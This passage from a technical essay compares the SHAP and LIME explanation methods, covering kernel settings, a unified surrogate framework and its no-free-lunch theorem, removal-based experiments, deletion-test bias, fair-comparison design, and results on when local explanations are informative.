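LIME's own settings can matter just as much. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) used LIME without binning to explain a random forest trained on wine data. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and narrowing it to 0.1 made every score zero. With the narrow kernel, nearly all the weight was on $x$ itself, which left LIME with almost nothing to fit.

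This is consistent with the earlier result that a narrow kernel gives leave-one-out scores, because that result assumes no penalty. When the other rows have almost no weight, even a small penalty can push all the coefficients to zero, so the effect of LIME's kernel depends on the penalty. Gaudel and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing rows at the desired distance from $x$ and weighting them equally. For a differentiable $f$, the scores then approach the gradient as the distance shrinks.

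### SHAP and LIME as approximations of the same function

A common framework would make it easier to line up the parts. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as solutions to one problem:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\bigl[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\bigr].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to $x$, its distribution $\mathcal Z$ is the neighbourhood, $\mathcal G$ is the set of allowed surrogates, and $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$. For LIME and KernelSHAP, $\xi$ is a vector of zeros and ones that multiplies $x$, and $\ell$ is the squared error. The two methods differ only in the kernel that defines $\mathcal Z$.

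Several of the other methods use gradients. Vanilla Gradients uses the gradient of $f$ at $x$, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of $x$. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line from zero to $x$ and multiplies the result by $x$.

This removes most of the differences in the first table, including an important one, SHAP's use of a reference distribution. The framework multiplies features by zero, which sets them to zero, so it replaces that distribution with a single baseline. For the loan model, the scores would be +0.12 and −0.18 instead of +0.02 and −0.06.

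The meaning of zero also depends on how the analyst scales the data. Han and colleagues centre each feature on its mean, then normalise it to the range from 0 to 1. If they did this exactly as described, zero is the lowest value of each feature. In their life expectancy data, a country with every feature "absent" would then have both the lowest recorded income and the lowest recorded infant mortality.

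In one of their own examples, methods that only switch features on and off can miss a periodic function completely. If $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ and $x=1$, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so the feature's score is 0. But this failure comes from the baseline. With background values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output is $2/\pi\approx0.64$, and the SHAP value is −0.64. That value would show that the feature matters, though it wouldn't reveal the whole curve.

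Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method by whether it recovers $f$ when $f$ itself belongs to $\mathcal G$. For a linear model on continuous data, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients return $w_i$ and meet this criterion. LIME and KernelSHAP return $w_ix_i$ and fail it, so Han and colleagues recommend them only for binary data. The criterion is sensible for someone who wants to reconstruct the function, but it's less relevant for someone who wants to compare an applicant with a baseline, since $w_ix_i$ is then the right answer.

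They also write that a surrogate with binary inputs can't truly approximate a function of continuous inputs. This is why Lahiri and Edakunni left SHAP's surrogate out of their grid.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The framework leads to a theorem about the limits of any single explanation. Define the distance between $f$ and the allowed surrogates as the worst error of the best surrogate:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_z \ell(f,g,z).$$

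Han and colleagues prove that if $g^*$ has a small error throughout one neighbourhood of $x$, there is another neighbourhood of $x$ where its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

To prove this, we choose the second neighbourhood to be the straight line from $x$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. The largest error on this line is then the largest error of $g^*$ anywhere, which can't be smaller than the largest error of the best surrogate.

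For example, let $f(x)=x^2$ between −1 and 1, and explain $x=0.5$ with a straight line. The tangent $g(x)=x-0.25$ has a squared error of at most 0.0001 within 0.1 of $x$, but at −1 it outputs −1.25 instead of 1, a squared error of about 5.06. The straight line with the smallest maximum squared error over the whole interval is the constant 0.5, whose squared error never exceeds 0.25. The tangent's squared error therefore rises far above $d=0.25$ between 0.5 and −1.

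The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that every surrogate has a large error somewhere unless $f$ is simple, but another method's surrogate could have an equally large error in the same place. The definition shows more directly that no method is best on every neighbourhood, because each method minimises the expected loss on its own neighbourhood and no other method can do better there. The theorem also gives no reason to care about the second neighbourhood, which may contain inputs that never occur.

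### Tests that favour one scale

Han and colleagues also illustrated the theorem with an experiment on two datasets, one on life expectancy with 20 features and one on home-equity loans with 24. For each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained 100 predictions per model. They then took the features that each explanation ranked lowest and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. A good explanation should rank features low only if changing them has little effect on the output.

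LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion (which zeroes one feature at a time), Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when it added noise. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input are also gradient-based, but both multiply the gradient by the input.

For a linear model, one can predict this result without running the tests. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $|w_ix_i|$, and adding noise changes it by $|w_i|$ times the size of the noise. Methods that return $w_ix_i$ therefore rank features perfectly on the first test, and methods that return $w_i$ rank them perfectly on the second. In the loan model above, zeroing income changes the output more than zeroing the loan does (0.18 versus 0.12), but adding a thousand dollars to income changes it less than adding the same amount to the loan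 (0.002 versus 0.01).

The neural networks were probably close to linear too. On the life-expectancy data, their test errors were about 0.000082, compared with 0.000098 for linear regression. This also limits what the experiment can show about SHAP and LIME, because the kernel affects the scores only if features interact, and they interact little in a nearly linear model. The two methods gave similar explanations when they shared the same on/off inputs and zero baseline, which suggests that the kernel mattered little here, but it could matter more in a model with stronger interactions.

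### Mixing removal rules and summaries

Covert and colleagues tested many more combinations of their three choices (removal rule, model behaviour and summary). They covered 80 methods, 68 of which were new.

| Dataset | Behaviour explained | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | Probability of a high income | 30 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Error on one image | 25 |
| Breast cancer | Error over the whole dataset | 25 |

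On all three datasets, they tried replacing absent features with default values, uniform draws, separate draws from each column, or whole background rows. They also used the surrogate regression described earlier, in which a second model estimates the conditional expectation from incomplete inputs. For the census data, they also trained a separate model for each subset of the 12 features.

They combined each removal rule with five summaries: the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, leave-one-out, the change in $v$ from adding the feature alone to the empty set, and the average of $v$ over the coalitions that include the feature.

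One comparison used 256 people in the census data and measured the average distance between explanations from methods that differed in only one choice. Among the summaries, the average over coalitions that include the feature differed greatly from the rest, while Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values. Among the removal rules, default values and uniform draws stood out from the others. Drawing columns separately gave nearly the same explanations as drawing whole background rows, so the dependence between absent features mattered little here.

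Covert and colleagues don't rank the three choices by importance, and their results don't support a ranking. Each behaviour appears with only one dataset and one model, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of the dataset and model. Removal rules and summaries both made a large difference, depending on which alternatives are compared.

The options didn't include LIME's regression or its tabular generator. But LIME's default kernel is nearly flat, so the Banzhaf value is a fair stand-in for its weights. The census results therefore suggest that switching from SHAP's weights to LIME's would have changed those explanations less than switching to default values or uniform draws.

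### Deletion tests have a removal rule too

Covert and colleagues compared the quality of the explanations using deletion tests on 100 digits. A deletion test removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and measures how much the model's error grows. The test itself needs a rule for removing pixels, so they ran it with three rules. The table gives the scores of the explanations based on Shapley values, where higher is better.

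| Removal rule in the explanation | Test sets pixels to zero | Test uses the second model | Test uses a new classifier trained with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default value (zero) | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Uniform draws | 5.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Columns drawn separately | 5.61 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Whole background rows | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Second model | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

Explanations that set pixels to zero ranked first when the test also set pixels to zero, and last on the other two tests. Explanations that use the second model ranked last on the zero test and first on the other two. The insertion test, which removes the least important pixels first, favoured the second model in the same way, but in its zero version neither default values nor whole background rows clearly won.

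The digits also show how a test can miss the same features as the explanation it evaluates. Black pixels already have a value of zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing and they always get a score of zero, even though the blank space at the top of a 4 is what distinguishes it from a 9. A deletion test that sets pixels to zero can't detect this omission, because it also leaves black pixels unchanged.

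The new classifier favours explanations that approximate a conditional expectation, even though none of the explanations used it, because a classifier that has learned to handle missing pixels approximates one too. Covert and colleagues add that it measures how much information the pixels contain, not how the original model uses them.

The choice of summary mattered about as much as the removal rule in this experiment. When the explanation and the test both use the second model, the deletion score ranges from 0.43 to 3.15 if only the summary changes. It ranges from 0.47 to 3.15 if the summary stays the Shapley value and only the explanation's removal rule changes.

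Shapley values did better than Banzhaf values on nearly all of these tests. This doesn't settle which weights are better either, because deletion and insertion tests use coalitions of every size, as the Shapley value does. The Banzhaf value mostly reflects coalitions with about half of the features, so it might do better on tests that use mainly coalitions of that size.

### Changing one part at a time

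A fair comparison of SHAP and LIME starts with using the same trained model, instances and output, such as a probability, for both. A dozen features give only 4,096 coalitions, so one can compute $v$ for all of them and reuse the values for every set of weights.

| Hold fixed | Change | What a difference in scores shows |
|---|---|---|
| On/off inputs and background data | Shapley kernel to LIME's kernel | The effect of the weights |
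| On/off inputs and weights | The reference distribution | The effect of the comparison group or of conditioning |
| Everything else | LIME's penalty, off to on | The effect of the penalty |
| Weights and penalty | On/off inputs to bins, with LIME's draws | The joint effect of representation and generator |
| All settings | The random seed | Noise |

The first step contains two changes, because the Shapley kernel also forces $g$ to match $f(x)$ exactly. One can separate them by changing the finite weights first and then dropping the exact match. The two changes in the fourth step have to be made together, because LIME's bins determine both the surrogate's inputs and which values count as absent.

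Changing one part at a time isn't quite enough, because the effect of one part can depend on another. The earlier fraud alarm, for example, goes off only if a payment is large, foreign and made at night. The table shows each feature's score for such a payment under two reference distributions, with equal weights standing in for LIME's.

| Weights | Baseline payment with none of the properties | Each property present in half of payments, independently |
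|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| Equal weights | 0.250 | 0.281 |

With the single baseline, switching from the Shapley kernel to equal weights lowers the score by 0.083. With the distribution, the same switch lowers it by only 0.010, because the interaction is weaker when properties treated as absent are sometimes present. Switching from the baseline to the distribution lowers the score under the Shapley kernel but raises it under equal weights.

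An analyst who runs two programs with different defaults is effectively comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. The scores differ by 0.052, but the analyst could attribute a difference of either 0.083 or 0.010 to the weights, depending on the order in which the weights and the reference distribution are changed. A study that varies both should therefore report every combination.

### Choosing the test and reporting the noise

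The test should depend on the question. If a lender wants to know what sets an applicant apart from other applicants, a removal test that draws absent values from the lender's own applicants is suitable. For an applicant who could borrow slightly less, the test should make small changes to $x$ and check whether the scores predict the new outputs. This requires first converting the scores to a common scale, and SHAP may well do badly because its scores compare $x$ with the whole background. For a researcher who can measure only some of the features, conditional removal is the better choice.

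An explanation can use the same removal rule as the test if the question being asked already determines that rule, but the result isn't evidence that the rule is good. The comparison must also use the same test for every explanation, since otherwise each method would be judged by its own standard.

A study should also report how often repeated runs of each method disagree. If SHAP and LIME disagree about the top feature no more often than two SHAP runs with different background rows do, sampling could explain all of the disagreement. The study should also list the background data, the number of coalitions and the seeds, and for LIME, the kernel width, the number of rows and whether binning was on.

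SHAP and LIME should also use the same amount of computation. With 30 features and 100 background rows, SHAP's default settings can use over 40 times as many synthetic inputs as LIME's. If SHAP is more stable than LIME at those settings, the extra inputs might be the only reason. Knab and colleagues, whose survey covers variants of LIME but not SHAP, warn that improving one property of LIME, such as locality, can worsen another, such as efficiency.

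Pratama and Tseng's 2026 comparison on consumer loans doesn't meet these conditions. SHAP and LIME differed in the number of applicants and in nearly every part of the method, so the comparison can't show why they ranked home ownership so differently. Burger's 2026 study comes closer because it changed only the synthetic inputs and measured the noise, but it covered only LIME, so it can't show how much of a disagreement with SHAP comes from the generator. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the generators of both methods, but a new generator also changes LIME's effective weights.

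### What a win would establish

If SHAP beat LIME in a comparison that met all these conditions, its scores would be better at predicting how the tested models respond to the changes made in the test. Users often want to know more than that, such as how the model treats other applicants.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when an explanation can support such conclusions. They start with a class of functions that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction $f(x)$ rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, on a large enough random sample of inputs, the functions that remain after it can produce fewer combinations of outputs than those that remained after the prediction alone.

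They prove that marginal SHAP is completely uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even with exact SHAP values. This is because the SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for synthetic rows that share at least one value with $x$. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn applicant almost never shares an exact value with $x$. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to the applicants in a finite sample, in tiny regions around each of them, without changing the SHAP values at $x$.

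The result holds for any finite number of SHAP explanations. It holds even for additive models, where the SHAP values give the exact height of each feature's curve at $x$ relative to its average. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, their height at one point does not constrain their height at nearby points.

Günther and colleagues don't give a separate theorem for LIME. They mention it as a variant of gradient explanations, which are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. But default LIME uses rows from all over the data and can't be computed from the gradient at $x$. A similar argument does work once LIME's synthetic rows are fixed, because a deep tree can match $f$ on all 5,000 of them and behave differently on every new applicant. So for models of unlimited complexity, even if one method did better in the comparison, its scores would not be a reliable guide to other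 predictions.

SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth of the tree. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so once it has used all its leaves to fit a sample, it cannot also produce arbitrary SHAP values. But the proof relies on a sample with more points than the tree has leaves, which could mean over a million applicants for a tree of depth 20. Being informative in this sense is therefore a weak requirement.

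Whether SHAP is informative can depend as much on the data as on the model. Günther and colleagues also consider functions that are constant on the cells of a grid, for which marginal SHAP is normally informative. If the two features are always equal, however, all the data lies on the grid's diagonal, and SHAP becomes uninformative for such functions with an average output of zero. The earlier objection to marginal sampling applies here in its strongest form, because changing the outputs off the diagonal can produce any SHAP values that the class allows without changing any prediction on real data.

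These results concern what a user can rule out with certainty. A conclusion that is usually right may be enough for someone debugging a model, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for this. Their framework doesn't yet cover conclusions that hold with high probability, which they leave to future work. A good benchmark can already provide some evidence for such conclusions by measuring how often the scores correctly predict the outputs for new applicants. But the evidence applies only to models like the ones in the benchmark, so if SHAP beats LIME on shallow trees, there is still little reason to trust SHAP's scores for a deep forest.
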